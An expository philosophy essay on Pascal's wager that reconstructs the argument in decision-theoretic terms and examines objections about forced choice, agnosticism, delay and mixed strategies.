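# Pascal's wager: forced choice, the cost of belief, and the conditions under which a wager would hold

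## Pascal's argument and the decision theory behind it

Pascal's wager is an argument for betting that God exists. A person who cannot find out whether there is a God must still live either as a believer or not, and living as a believer risks something finite for the chance of an infinite reward. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician and religious writer. Philosophy Now's *Blaise Pascal* reports that in the summer of 1654 a gambling question from the Chevalier de Méré led him to exchange letters with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat, which laid the foundations of probability theory. That November he had an intense religious experience and kept a written record of it sewn into his clothes for the rest of his life. He then became a regular visitor to Port-Royal, an abbey of the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that taught that faith was a gift of God that nobody could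 earn.

Pascal never finished his planned defence of Christianity. His notes for it came out in 1670, eight years after his death, as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal* attributes his standing in French literature mainly to that book. The wager is the note headed "Infinite—nothing", which is fragment 233 in older editions, 418 in Lafuma's and 680 in Sellier's. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, quotes Ian Hacking's description of the manuscript as two pieces of paper with "handwriting going in all directions", full of erasures and afterthoughts. Hacking and Hájek both find three separate arguments for wagering tangled together in it, and Hájek adds a fourth, from the closing lines, that wagering already brings benefits in this life.

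Pascal begins the argument in *Pensées* by giving up on proof. If there is a God, he writes, God has neither parts nor limits, so human beings can know neither what he is nor whether he is. "Reason can decide nothing here." The argument that follows therefore cannot be evidence that God exists. Paul Saka's *Pascal's Wager about God*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates epistemic arguments for theism, which aim to show that God exists, from pragmatic ones, which aim to show that believing in God is good for us or the right thing to do. The wager is pragmatic. Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, argues that Pascal does not even try to fix how probable God's existence is, and offers only a rule for action. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still think that God probably does not exist.

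### Options, states and expected utility

The modern version of the argument uses a decision table. Each row is an *option*, something the agent can do, and each column is a *state*, a way the world might be that the agent does not control. Each cell holds a *utility*, a number for how much the agent values the outcome of that option in that state. The agent's *credence* in a state is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives it.

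Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with a coin bet. You win $10 on heads, lose $1 on tails, and win or lose nothing if you decline. Assume that a dollar is worth the same to you however many you have.

| | Heads (credence 0.5) | Tails (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the credence in its column. Taking the bet gives (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining gives 0. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, if there is one, so a rational agent would take this bet.

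The bet's expected value depends on both your credence and the prize. If you suspect that the coin is crooked and your credence in heads is *p*, the bet is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is more than 1/11. With a prize of $1,000, the threshold drops to 1/1,001. The larger the prize, the smaller the credence you need, and Pascal's best-known argument takes this to its limit by making the prize infinite.

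A decision table depends on how its states and options are listed. A list of states is *exhaustive* if it leaves no possibility out, and *mutually exclusive* if no two of the states can hold together. Heads and tails exclude each other, but they are exhaustive only if we ignore a coin that lands on its edge. The options must meet the same two conditions, and the last row is usually a catch-all, as when "decline" covers everything other than taking the bet. Any pair of the form "X" and "not X", such as Pascal's "God is" and "He is not", passes both tests by logic alone. But each column must also be narrow enough for every option to have one definite outcome in it. If the bet paid one sum for tails and another for a coin on its edge, a single column headed "not heads" would be too broad, because taking the bet would have two possible outcomes in it.

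Some decisions don't require credences. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a magician's coin that you know nothing about, so it may have two heads or two tails. You win $1 for a correct call, and your opponent pays you an extra $1 for betting on heads because he likes such bets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 2 | 1 |
| Call tails | 0 | 1 |

Betting on heads *weakly dominates* betting on tails because it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. It also meets a stricter condition, *superdominance*, because its worst result (1) is at least as good as the best result of betting on tails (1), and it does strictly better in one column.

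The two conditions differ if we add $5 to both cells in the tails column. Betting on heads then yields $2 if the coin lands heads and $6 if it lands tails, while betting on tails yields $0 or $6. Betting on heads still does at least as well however the coin lands, but its worst result, $2, is now less than the best result of betting on tails, $6. The difference matters if your choice can influence the coin. If betting on either side made the coin land that way, you would do better to bet on tails, for $6 instead of $2, even though betting on heads is weakly dominant. In the original table, no such influence could make betting on heads turn out worse than betting on tails.

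### The three arguments in the text

Pascal first answers an imagined opponent who would rather not bet: "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." Since reason favours neither side, he then compares what each bet would mean for happiness: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Hájek, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, presents this as a table with words in place of numbers.

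| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything to gain | Nothing changes |
| Wager against God | Misery | Nothing changes |

In this table the first option superdominates the second. Its worst result, that nothing changes, is as good as the second option's best result, and its result in the left-hand column is much better. The argument does not yet use infinity or probability.

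That last feature is a weakness as well as a strength. For someone who is certain that there is no God, only the right-hand column counts, and the two rows tie there, so nothing obliges that person to wager. The tie is also doubtful, because a few lines earlier Pascal listed "the true" among the things a bettor can lose, and error among the things our nature shuns. By his own account, a believer who turns out to be wrong has lost something. The opponent objects, "I may perhaps wager too much." Instead of defending the tie, Pascal counts the stake as one life and starts to calculate.

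Pascal first assumes "an equal risk of gain and of loss", which amounts to a credence of 1/2 in God's existence. Staking your one life on an even chance of *W* lives has an expected value of *W*/2 lives. With two lives to win, the expected value equals the stake, so you might play or not. With three, it is one and a half lives, and a player who has to play would be imprudent not to stake the one life. Pascal's prize is far greater than three lives, since it is an eternity of happy life.

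The weak point is the premise that God is as likely to exist as not, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Presumably Pascal gets it from the claim that reason can decide nothing. But two exhaustive possibilities need not be equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its chance of winning is not one in two. Thomas Morris's defence of the premise covers only an agent who has evidence on both sides and finds it evenly balanced.

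Pascal argues that the wager is worth taking whenever there is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", with a finite stake and an infinity of happy life to win. This reasoning draws directly on his work on gambling. Méré's problem was how to divide the pot when players break off a game before the end. Suppose two players put in $10 each, agree that the first to win three fair rounds takes the $20, and have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. The next round would have given the leader either the whole $20 or a tied score worth $10, with equal chances, so the leader's fair share is $15. The French word for such a settlement was *parti*, and Thirouin quotes Pascal's definition of it as a division so fair that each player is indifferent between taking his share and playing on.

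The decisive sentence of the third argument is, in French, *Cela ôte tout parti*. Trotter's translation, the source of the English quotations here, has "It is all divided", which is hard to understand. John Warrington's version, in *Pascal's Wager* (1932), is "That removes all doubt as to choice", and Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, prefer "There's no decision left". Thirouin's reading explains how the phrase can mean this. The game is already under way, and the unbeliever is a player who wants to stop and take his share, which is the rest of an earthly life. But no finite share is a fair exchange for a chance at an infinite prize, so there is no *parti* to calculate and the only reasonable course is to play on.

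Pascal then answers an objection that still has some appeal. The objection is that the stake is certain and the gain uncertain, and that the infinite distance between certainty and uncertainty cancels the infinite prize. He replies that every gambler stakes a certainty to gain an uncertainty, without acting unreasonably, and that the distance between the two depends on the odds and is not infinite. The uncertainty of the gain, he writes, "is proportioned to the certainty of the stake" according to the chances of winning and losing.

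Thirouin warns against turning such sentences into modern equations, since Pascal had no explicit idea of probability as the ratio of favourable cases to possible ones. The warning is fair as history. Hájek shows all the same, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, that this sentence contains the rule of expected utility. Let *P* be the chance of winning, *W* the prize and *f* the fair stake. The player puts up *f* for certain and stands to gain *W* − *f*. Pascal's proportion is then

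*f* / (*W* − *f*) = *P* / (1 − *P*)

Multiplying out gives *f* − *fP* = *PW* − *fP*, so *f* = *PW*. The fair stake is the prize times the chance of winning it. For three lives at even odds, that is one and a half lives, as before. If *W* is infinite, the fair stake is infinite for every ordinary chance *P* above zero, so no finite stake is too much. A few lines later Pascal again speaks of "equal risks of gain and of loss", though equal risks are no longer necessary to his argument.

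Others had reasoned this way before Pascal. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, quotes the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond, who in 1637 weighed a few hours of pleasure against an eternity of happiness or torment, and the English theologian William Chillingworth, who in 1638 compared faith to spending a penny on a small hope of a hundred thousand pounds. Alam (2011), in *Pragmatic Arguments in the Qur’ān for Belief*, relates that several centuries earlier the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali had argued that someone in doubt about the afterlife should act as if there were one, just as a hungry man leaves his food alone when told that a snake has spat venom on it.

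### The standard form

Most philosophers who write about "Pascal's wager" mean the third argument, which they usually present as three premises and a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this version:

1. There are two states, one with God and one without, and two options, wagering for God and wagering against. The table below gives the utilities, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ in it stand for finite numbers.
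2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive credence *p* (and not an infinitely small one).
3. Rationality requires you to choose the option with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

Therefore rationality requires you to wager for God.

| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

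Here *f*₁ is the life of a believer if God does not exist, *f*₂ is what happens to an unbeliever if God exists, and *f*₃ is the life of an unbeliever if God does not exist. "Wagering for God" can mean either believing or taking up practices meant to lead to belief, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

Three rules govern the infinite entry. Adding any ordinary number to ∞ leaves ∞. Multiplying ∞ by any ordinary number above zero also leaves ∞. Multiplying it by zero gives zero, by convention. The expression ∞ − ∞ has no value at all, and a table that produces it cannot rank the options. With these rules the two expected utilities are

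E(wager for God) = (∞ × *p*) + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) = ∞

E(wager against God) = *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), a finite number.

An infinite number beats a finite one, and the conclusion follows.

If *p* is one in a million, the mistaken believer's life is worth −1,000, the correct unbeliever's is worth 1,000, and *f*₂ is 0, then wagering against God is worth 999.999 and wagering for God is worth ∞. If the reward is one million instead of ∞, the chance of the reward contributes 1, the chance of a mistaken faith subtracts 999.999, and wagering for God is worth about −999. So the cost of belief drops out of Pascal's calculation only because the reward is infinite. With a finite reward of almost any size, he would have to show that the cost is small.

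Commentators disagree about *f*₂. Michael Martin and others read the "misery" of the unbeliever as damnation and set it at minus infinity. Jordan Howard Sobel keeps it finite, and Hájek and Jackson agree, because Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. The dispute hardly matters within this table, since a worse fate for the unbeliever only widens the gap between the two rows. It also doesn't matter here if God helps people to wager, which would make God's existence likelier given that you wager. As long as the credence in the top left-hand cell is positive and finite, the top row still has infinite expected utility.

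### Where the argument is open to attack

A person who accepts the three premises and their conclusion may still be unable to believe. Pascal's opponent protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe", and Pascal tells him to start by acting like a believer. A person might also agree that prudence recommends the wager but hold that morality forbids it, for instance because it is wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence.

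The decision rule in premise 3 also has critics whose objections are unrelated to religion. Puzzle cases such as the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes seem to show that maximising expected utility can lead to choices that look plainly worse. A more specific worry is that the rule applies only "when there is one", that is, when one option has a higher expected utility than every other. If that option's expected utility is infinite, other options can easily match it.

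Premise 2 excludes the strict atheist, whose credence in God is 0. Since ∞ × 0 = 0, the infinite payoff adds nothing to this person's expected utility. The choice then depends on whether *f*₁ or *f*₃ is larger, and the argument does not show that *f*₁ is. Other people may have no definite credence in God at all, and Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing could even be read as recommending this.

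The infinite value in Pascal's decision matrix conflicts with continuity, one of the usual axioms of decision theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Let A be salvation, B one dollar, and C nothing. If salvation is worth ∞, every gamble with any chance of it is better than the dollar, and a gamble with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. Premise 1 therefore conflicts with the theory that premise 3 relies on, and defenders of the wager have to drop the axiom or settle for a finite reward. Hájek has argued that continuity is not a requirement of reason.

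The two columns cover every possibility because one negates the other, but they may be too broad. "God does not exist" means only that Pascal's God does not, which leaves room for other gods who reward and punish on different terms. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could use the same reasoning just as well.

The rows have the same logical form but raise a separate problem. Pascal's opponent objects that "the true course is not to wager at all," which would add a third row. The table can omit this row only if it matches "wager against God" in every cell, so that a person who declines to choose gets the same outcomes as the unbeliever. Philosophers call such a situation a forced choice, and Pascal offers only "You are embarked" to show that this is one.

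## Is the choice really between two options?

The opponent in Pascal's dialogue blames Christians for betting at all, whichever side they choose, since nobody can know how the coin will land. Pascal replies only that the wager "is not optional" and moves on to the stakes. *Pascal Against Agnosticism* (2006), a blog essay, treats this exchange as the heart of the fragment. On that reading, Pascal is arguing with an agnostic who thinks it irrational to decide without proof, and an atheist could use the same argument to push the agnostic towards disbelief. Commentators have not always noticed how little Pascal says to support the premise that everyone must bet. Golding (1996), in *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review of nine essays on the wager, complained that none of them asked whether the choice is forced.

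### What makes a choice forced

The best-known definition of a forced choice comes from the American philosopher and psychologist William James (1842–1910). His essay *The Will to Believe* (1896) calls a decision between two hypotheses an "option", so the word refers to the whole decision, not to one row of a decision table. An option is forced when it rests on "a complete logical disjunction, with no possibility of not choosing." The choice between going out with your umbrella and going out without it is avoidable, because you can stay at home. "Either love me or hate me" is avoidable too, since you may feel nothing for me, and so is "Either call my theory true or call it false", since you may decline to judge. But "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because anyone who doesn't accept the truth goes without it.

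Later in the essay James calls religion a forced option "so far as that good goes", meaning the good that religion promises to believers. If we suspend judgement, he argues, we avoid error if religion is false, but if it is true we lose the good "just as certainly as if we positively chose to disbelieve." He compares this to a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he is not perfectly sure that she will prove an angel, and so loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

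By James's definition, "Accept this truth or go without it" is a forced choice because everyone must do one or the other, just as everyone either buys a lottery ticket or goes without one. His remark about religion is about what people get as a result. The doubter and the denier may end up equally badly off, but this doesn't follow from the choice being forced.

Pascal's argument needs two claims. The first is that everyone either wagers for God or does not, which is true whatever God is like. The second is that everyone who does not wager for God gets the same result, which is a claim about payoffs and may be false. The two-row table conflates these claims by labeling the row for not wagering for God "wager against God", which suggests a convinced atheist. That row has only one entry in each column, *f*₂ if God exists and *f*₃ if not, so the table assigns the atheist's payoffs to everyone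 who does not wager for God.

Hájek openly changes the label in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He takes wagering for God to be a way of life that continues until death, and he counts anyone who fails to embark on it at a given time as wagering against God at that time. This works as a definition, and it makes the two rows contradictories. But someone who holds off today and embarks next year has wagered against God today and may still receive the infinite reward, so her payoff is not *f*₂.

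An everyday case shows the same mistake. Suppose you have a job interview in another city, and you list your options as taking the eight o'clock train and not taking it. The list is complete, but it would be wrong to write "miss the interview" across the second row of your decision table, because you could drive. Van Cleave's textbook chapter *Pragmatic arguments and the ethics of belief* opens with the question of whether someone with evenly balanced evidence should be agnostic, then gives everyone who does not believe, agnostics included, the same payoff in each state.

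### The options inside the second row

At least six different options share the row.

| Option | Its payoff is the same as refusal if | Its payoff is different if |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | God gives the reward only to those who wager | God also rewards some sincere atheists |
| Agnosticism | Only belief or practice earns the reward | God treats doubt more kindly than denial, or avoiding error has a value of its own |
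| Honest inquiry | God rewards only those who have found him before they die | God rewards seeking, or the inquirer learns enough in time to wager |
| Delay | Death comes first, or God turns away latecomers | The agent wagers in time |
| Half-hearted practice | God demands a whole life | Partial devotion earns part of the reward, or some chance of it |
| Prayer without belief | God rewards only belief | God counts the effort, or the effort leads to belief |

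A person who does not wager can pick the best of these options, so wagering has to be better than all of them. The difficulty depends on the size of the reward. Let *s* be the share of the reward that one of these options would bring if God exists, from 0 (the same as refusal) to 1 (the same as wagering). The option is then worth *p* × *s* × *G*, minus whatever the person gives up by choosing it.

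Suppose the credence is *p* = 0.01, the reward is *G* = 10,000 and a lifetime of wagering has a cost of 50. Wagering is then worth 100 − 50 = 50. Agnosticism has no cost, so it does better than wagering if it would bring more than half of the reward. Half-hearted practice at a cost of 10 does better if it would bring more than 60%. With a reward of 100,000, these thresholds rise to 95% for agnosticism and 96% for half-hearted practice. If the reward is large but finite, Pascal can therefore be far wrong about the second row and still be right about what to do. If the reward is infinite, any positive share of it is infinite too, so the options tie, much as they do when someone lets a coin decide whether to wager.

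### Does the agnostic lose what the atheist loses?

The strongest reason to treat agnosticism as refusal is that the two look alike in practice. James holds that we measure belief by action, and that a person who waits for better evidence meanwhile acts "more or less as if religion were not true". If the reward goes to those who pray, take the sacraments and reorder their lives, then an agnostic who does none of this has acted just as the atheist has. James ends by quoting the judge James Fitzjames Stephen on travellers caught in a snowstorm on a mountain pass, who will die if they take the wrong road and also if they stand still.

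Both comparisons assume what the agnostic disputes. A man cannot marry a woman he never asks, but the agnostic can question whether God's favour works like a marriage proposal. James is fairly open about this assumption. His "religious hypothesis" has two parts, that the best things are the more eternal things and that we are better off even now if we believe so. If the hypothesis is true, anyone who fails to believe therefore loses the present benefit. The choice is forced on this account of religion, but someone with a different account need not agree that it is. James's benefit also comes in this life, whereas Pascal's comes after death and depends on what God decides to do.

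The philosopher Randolph Feezell, who defends what he calls an "agnostic wager", accepts that the issue is forced with respect to benefits but denies that it is forced with respect to truth and error, because an agnostic can suspend belief and so avoid being wrong. If God exists, the atheist is mistaken and the agnostic is not. If God does not exist, the atheist has a true belief that the agnostic lacks. These differences are finite, so they are negligible next to an infinite reward. They matter only if the reward is modest or if agnostics have some chance of it.

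Feezell argues that Pascal cannot justifiably deny them that chance, because he admits that we cannot know what God is and then fills in the table as if he knew how God treats an honest doubter. God might reward honest doubt instead of punishing it. Terence Penelhum, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects that a divine plan that deprives honest non-believers of eternal happiness is unjust. Philip Quinn replies that God does not owe anyone infinite bliss and may give it to whom he pleases.

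Golding thinks that Quinn's answer deals with the charge of injustice, but he points out that it also helps the agnostic, because a God who owes bliss to nobody is free to give it to agnostics as well. Jeff Jordan, who edited the essays, had written that most people see no reason to think that atheism or agnosticism could lead to an infinite reward. Golding replies that most people who give the traditional God any credence would allow some chance that at least some atheists and agnostics are saved. That seems right, and it undermines the claim that everyone in the second row certainly gets the same finite result. But it does not show that agnosticism is as good a bet as wagering, because the agnostic's chance of the reward would have to be about as high as the wagerer's, and Golding gives no reason to think that it is.

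Agnosticism also comes in more than one kind. Why Evolution Is True's *An updated Pascal's Wager* (2015) quotes and criticises the philosopher Gary Gutting, who told religious doubters to prefer a "doubt of desire" to a "doubt of indifference". The two-row table gives the same payoff to an agnostic who hopes there is a God and keeps looking as to one who never thinks about the matter.

### Seeking, hoping and going through the motions

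Pascal distinguished people who seek God from people who are indifferent. His notes include a plan for "A letter to incite to the search after God", and in another fragment he sorts people into those who have found God and serve him, those who seek him without having found him, and those who do neither. He calls the seekers unhappy but reasonable, and the indifferent unhappy and foolish. Anderson and Collette quote a further passage in which God gives signs of himself that only those who seek him can see. Pascal evidently expected honest inquiry to succeed, and if it does, the seeker ends up in the top row of the table. Someone who dies while still seeking is a harder case. According to Paul Draper, who introduced a debate between Jordan and the philosopher John Schellenberg, Jordan suggested that God might want people to seek him freely before they believe. If so, it would be odd for God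 to treat an unfinished search as a refusal.

Half-hearted practice is harder to defend on Pascal's terms. He requires the bettor to stake everything ("you must give all"), and Hájek thinks it obvious that Pascal would not promise salvation to someone who wagered only on the last Thursday of each month. But Hájek's claim is about what Pascal meant, and Pascal gives no argument that God judges so strictly. A God who considered effort might well distinguish someone who goes to church once a month from someone who never goes.

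Prayer without belief is harder to place, because it may already count as wagering. Pascal's advice to act like a believer includes taking holy water and having masses said. If wagering means adopting practices that foster belief, then an unbeliever who prays for that reason is wagering for God from the first day. If it means believing, he is wagering against God until he believes, and he may die before then. Hájek mentions a possible reply on Pascal's behalf, that the genuine effort shows a pureness of heart that God would fully reward. In the same debate, which Internet Infidels published, Jordan describes a castaway who lights a fire without believing that anyone will see it. Lighting the fire still makes sense, and praying might too, even for someone who doubts that anyone will hear.

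Schellenberg (2008), in *Jordan's Jamesian Wager*, takes the point much further with his "many attitudes" objection. Jordan argues that religious belief benefits people in this life even if there is no God, but he compares belief only with having no religious belief. Schellenberg replies that this alternative lumps together people who believe that nature is all there is, people in complete doubt, people who doubt but hope, people who act as if a religion were true, and people who have faith without belief. By faith without belief he means voluntarily assenting to a religious claim, by picturing the world as one in which it is true and living accordingly, without thinking that the evidence supports it. Such a person can join a congregation and draw on its support and optimism, so Schellenberg thinks she will get whatever earthly benefits the believer gets. She also avoids the self-deception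 that he thinks people must practise to make themselves believe on weak evidence.

He is right that the alternative to belief includes all these attitudes, but he lacks the evidence to conclude that faith without belief is at least as rewarding. The studies in the debate compare religious people with others, and he infers by analogy that people who have faith without belief would do as well. Jordan (2008), in *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful*, likened him to a prophet founding a new religion and complained that his various kinds of faith were fuzzy.

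Jordan gives a better reply in *A Problem with Theistic Hope*, which examines the view that the evidence for theism is too weak to permit belief but that people may hope it is true and act on that hope. John Stuart Mill is among the view's supporters. The problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* explains it, is that people who regularly imitate believers tend to become believers. Someone who wants to live religiously on hope alone would have to keep practising while guarding against coming to believe. This is a difficulty for Mill and Schellenberg, but it helps Pascal, who recommends religious practices because they lead to belief. If they work as he says, hope and prayer without belief are early stages of wagering, at least for people who keep them up long enough.

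### What it costs to wait a year

Delay can be put into numbers. Suppose that God rewards everyone who is wagering when they die, however late they began. Someone who intends to wager can start today or in a year's time. Waiting saves one year's cost. The risk is that she dies during that year, in which case she loses the reward if God exists and rewards wagering. The expected loss is the chance of death that year, times *p*, times *G*, so waiting pays when

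yearly cost > (chance of death that year) × *p* × *G*

If the yearly cost is 1, the chance of death is 1 in 1,000 and *p* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.00001 × *G*, and waiting is better unless *G* exceeds 100,000.

A young person can therefore think the wager worth making and still be right to put it off. If she has fifty years to live, wagering from now on costs 50 in total, so at *p* = 0.01 it is worth doing for any reward above 5,000. If the reward is between 5,000 and 100,000, however, she should wait before starting. This range exists because the risk of death rises with age. If her yearly risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 for ever, she could expect to live a thousand years, the total cost would be 1,000, and waiting would be better exactly when the wager was not worth making at all. With a reward of 20,000, she should start when her yearly risk of death passes 1 in 200.

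The calculation makes delay look better than it is in some respects, because it assumes that she will start next year and that wagering takes effect at once. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that she never starts, the threshold falls from 100,000 to about 9,100. If the reward depends on belief, and Pascal's regimen takes ten years to produce it, waiting a year exposes her to the risk of dying ten years from now, which is higher than her risk this year.

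Waiting a year is worth more, however, if she uses it to inquire. With a reward of 10,000, wagering at once is worth 100 − 50 = 50. If a year's free inquiry would settle whether God exists, which is a very generous assumption, she would take up a religious life only in the one case in a hundred where it brings the reward, and the plan would be worth about 99. Pascal's opponent asks for something like this when he asks whether there is any way of "seeing the faces of the cards", and Pascal sends him to "Scripture and the rest". That answer is hard to reconcile with the remark that reason can decide nothing. Inquiry may be worth waiting for if it can change her credence, but otherwise it only delays the wager. She could wager first and inquire afterwards, but Pascal warns that religious practices will "deaden your acuteness", which would leave her poorly prepared to weigh evidence.

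If the reward is infinite, waiting is never worthwhile. As long as her chance of death and her credence are both above zero, waiting a year carries an infinite expected loss and spares her only one year's burden of belief. The same is true of waiting a day, even to inquire, unless seekers who die searching also get the reward. But this result comes from comparing what she risks with what she saves. If she compares the totals instead, starting next year has an expected utility of 0.999 × 0.01 × ∞, which is also ∞, so maximizing expected utility no longer requires her to start today.

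## Leaving belief to chance: why an infinite reward does not single out wagering

Putting off the wager for a year lowers a person's chance of the reward but not her expected utility, because a smaller chance of an infinite reward is still worth ∞. By the same reasoning she can give up far more of her chance. Suppose she tosses a fair coin, meaning to wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, since a chance device picks the option for her. If the coin lands heads, her expected utility is ∞. If it lands tails, it is some finite number, *F*. Before the toss, then,

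E(toss the coin) = (½ × ∞) + (½ × *F*) = ∞

Wagering outright is also worth ∞, so the two plans tie, and she can no longer use premise 3 of the standard argument to choose between them. They tie however small her chance of wagering is, as long as it is above zero. If she buys a ticket in a million-ticket lottery and wagers only if it wins, she will almost certainly wager against God, but her plan is still worth (1/1,000,000 × ∞) plus something finite, which is ∞.

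In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid because all three premises could be true and the conclusion false. He credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. Jeffrey had noticed that a 0.99 chance of heaven and a 0.01 chance come out equally good, although anyone would and should prefer the first. Duff had stated the essentials of the objection in 1986.

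A defender might answer that the coin toss is not in Pascal's table, so the objection is really to premise 1. Hájek replies that a decision table normally lists only the pure options, because its entries already fix what each mixture of them is worth. The mixtures could not all be listed as extra rows anyway, since there is one for every probability between 0 and 1. He adds that it may not matter much whether the fault lies in premise 1, because the argument is unsound either way. Hájek and Jackson note that the argument still shows that one should not wager against God outright, since doing so has a finite expected utility.

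Duff's version of the objection threatens even this. He wrote that no course of action can make it certain that he will not come to believe in God. Every course of action therefore carries some chance of the infinite reward, and so has infinite expected utility. Going out for a beer or tying a shoe might end in conversion, and so might devil worship, which is about as close as anyone can come to wagering against God. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, quote Duff's conclusion that he has no reason to try to make his own belief more likely, since its expected value is already infinite.

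The conclusion follows only for someone who gives her own conversion a credence above 0. Hájek offers one reason why everyone should. Many philosophers accept *regularity*, the requirement that a rational person give a credence of 0 only to contradictions, because someone who gave 0 to anything else could never learn that it was true. A defender of Pascal can hardly object, since regularity would also establish premise 2, that God's existence deserves a positive credence. But Hájek doesn't need regularity. His argument requires only that the person think she might one day change her mind, which is hard to rule out for anyone who has read about converts.

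If every act has the same expected utility, decision theory no longer gives anyone a reason to look before crossing the road. Hájek takes this as proof that something is wrong with either decision theory or the use of ∞ as a utility within it.

### Tossing again after a loss

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, answers that a person who leaves belief to chance will have to choose again. Suppose she plans to believe in God if an *n*-sided die lands on 1. Before the roll, the plan has infinite expected utility. If another number comes up, she is still an unbeliever with no prospect of the reward, and whatever made the first roll rational makes it rational to roll again. If she keeps rolling, then with probability 1 the die will land on 1 after a finite number of rolls. In principle, she could roll as fast as she likes, because any stretch of time contains infinitely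 many instants. Monton concludes that, since she can foresee that she will end up believing, she should skip the rolling and choose to believe now.

Hájek had written in a note to his own paper that a losing toss does not change her expectation, because by Pascal's standards she still has infinite expected utility whatever she does next. Monton compares the coin to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. Monton is right that the plan is worthless once the coin has landed tails. But if Duff's point holds, Hájek is right that her expectation is still infinite, because she may still end up wagering for some other reason. The disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary acts carry infinite expected utility, and Monton admits that his reply does not address that claim. He limits his conclusion to people who can believe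 or disbelieve at will.

Even for them, his last step is weak. Suppose she rolls a million-sided die on each of her next fifty birthdays. Her chance of ever wagering is about 1 in 20,000, yet on every birthday her plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. She could roll more often, but expected utility theory does not require it. Monton himself mentions a plan that his argument does not cover, in which she decides now to start believing in fifty years. No chance event spoils that plan, so its expected utility stays infinite throughout.

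Robertson replied to Monton in 2012 with a sequence of dice that does not lead to belief with probability 1, even if she rolls for ever. She wagers if a die lands on 1, and she uses a bigger die each time: 4 sides for the first roll, 9 for the second, 16 for the third, and (*n* + 1)² for roll number *n*. Every roll has a positive chance of success, so every roll has infinite expected utility. The chance of losing roll *n* is

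1 − 1/(*n* + 1)² = [*n*/(*n* + 1)] × [(*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1)]

To lose every roll so far she must lose each one, so the chances multiply. For the first three rolls this gives

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4)

The 3/2 cancels the 2/3, and the 4/3 cancels the 3/4, leaving the first and last factors, 1/2 × 5/4 = 5/8. The chance of losing all *N* rolls is 1/2 × (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 1), which is about 0.505 for a hundred rolls and approaches one half as *N* grows. Her chance of ever wagering is therefore also one half. Someone who follows Monton's advice to keep rolling can have an even chance of never believing.

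Easwaran and Monton answered in the same year that the series need not take for ever. If she makes the first roll in half a minute, the second in a quarter of a minute, and so on, she will finish infinitely many rolls in one minute. If she has lost them all, she faces the same choice, and the argument for rolling applies again. They showed that if she rolls at *uncountably* many times, too many to number first, second, third and so on, she will wager with probability 1, however the sizes of the dice vary.

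To see why, we can group the rolls into those with a chance of success above 1/2, those above 1/4, those above 1/8 and so on. Every roll with a positive chance is in at least one group. If every group were finite, we could list all the rolls by going through the groups in order, so the rolls would be countable. But they are uncountable, so at least one group is infinite, and its rolls all have a chance of success above some fixed positive number. Infinitely many such independent rolls produce at least one success with probability 1.

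The mathematics is sound, but no human being will roll uncountably many dice, and it's unclear why a fact about someone able to do so should oblige someone who can't. Hájek has since suggested that a person facing the wager keep deliberating instead. Deliberation might end in wagering, so it too has infinite expected utility, and as long as that remains true she can go on thinking without falling short of the maximum. This plan needs no dice or series of losses, so the mathematics of repeated rolls does not apply to it.

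### A rule for breaking the tie

George Schlesinger proposed a simpler remedy in 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule is that when several bets all have infinite expected utility, you should take the one most likely to win. Wagering outright gives a better chance of the reward than tossing a coin, so she should wager outright. *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, a 2012 blog post, applies the idea to Duff's version as well. The post accepts that having a beer might lead someone to God, but argues that she should do whatever is more likely to do so.

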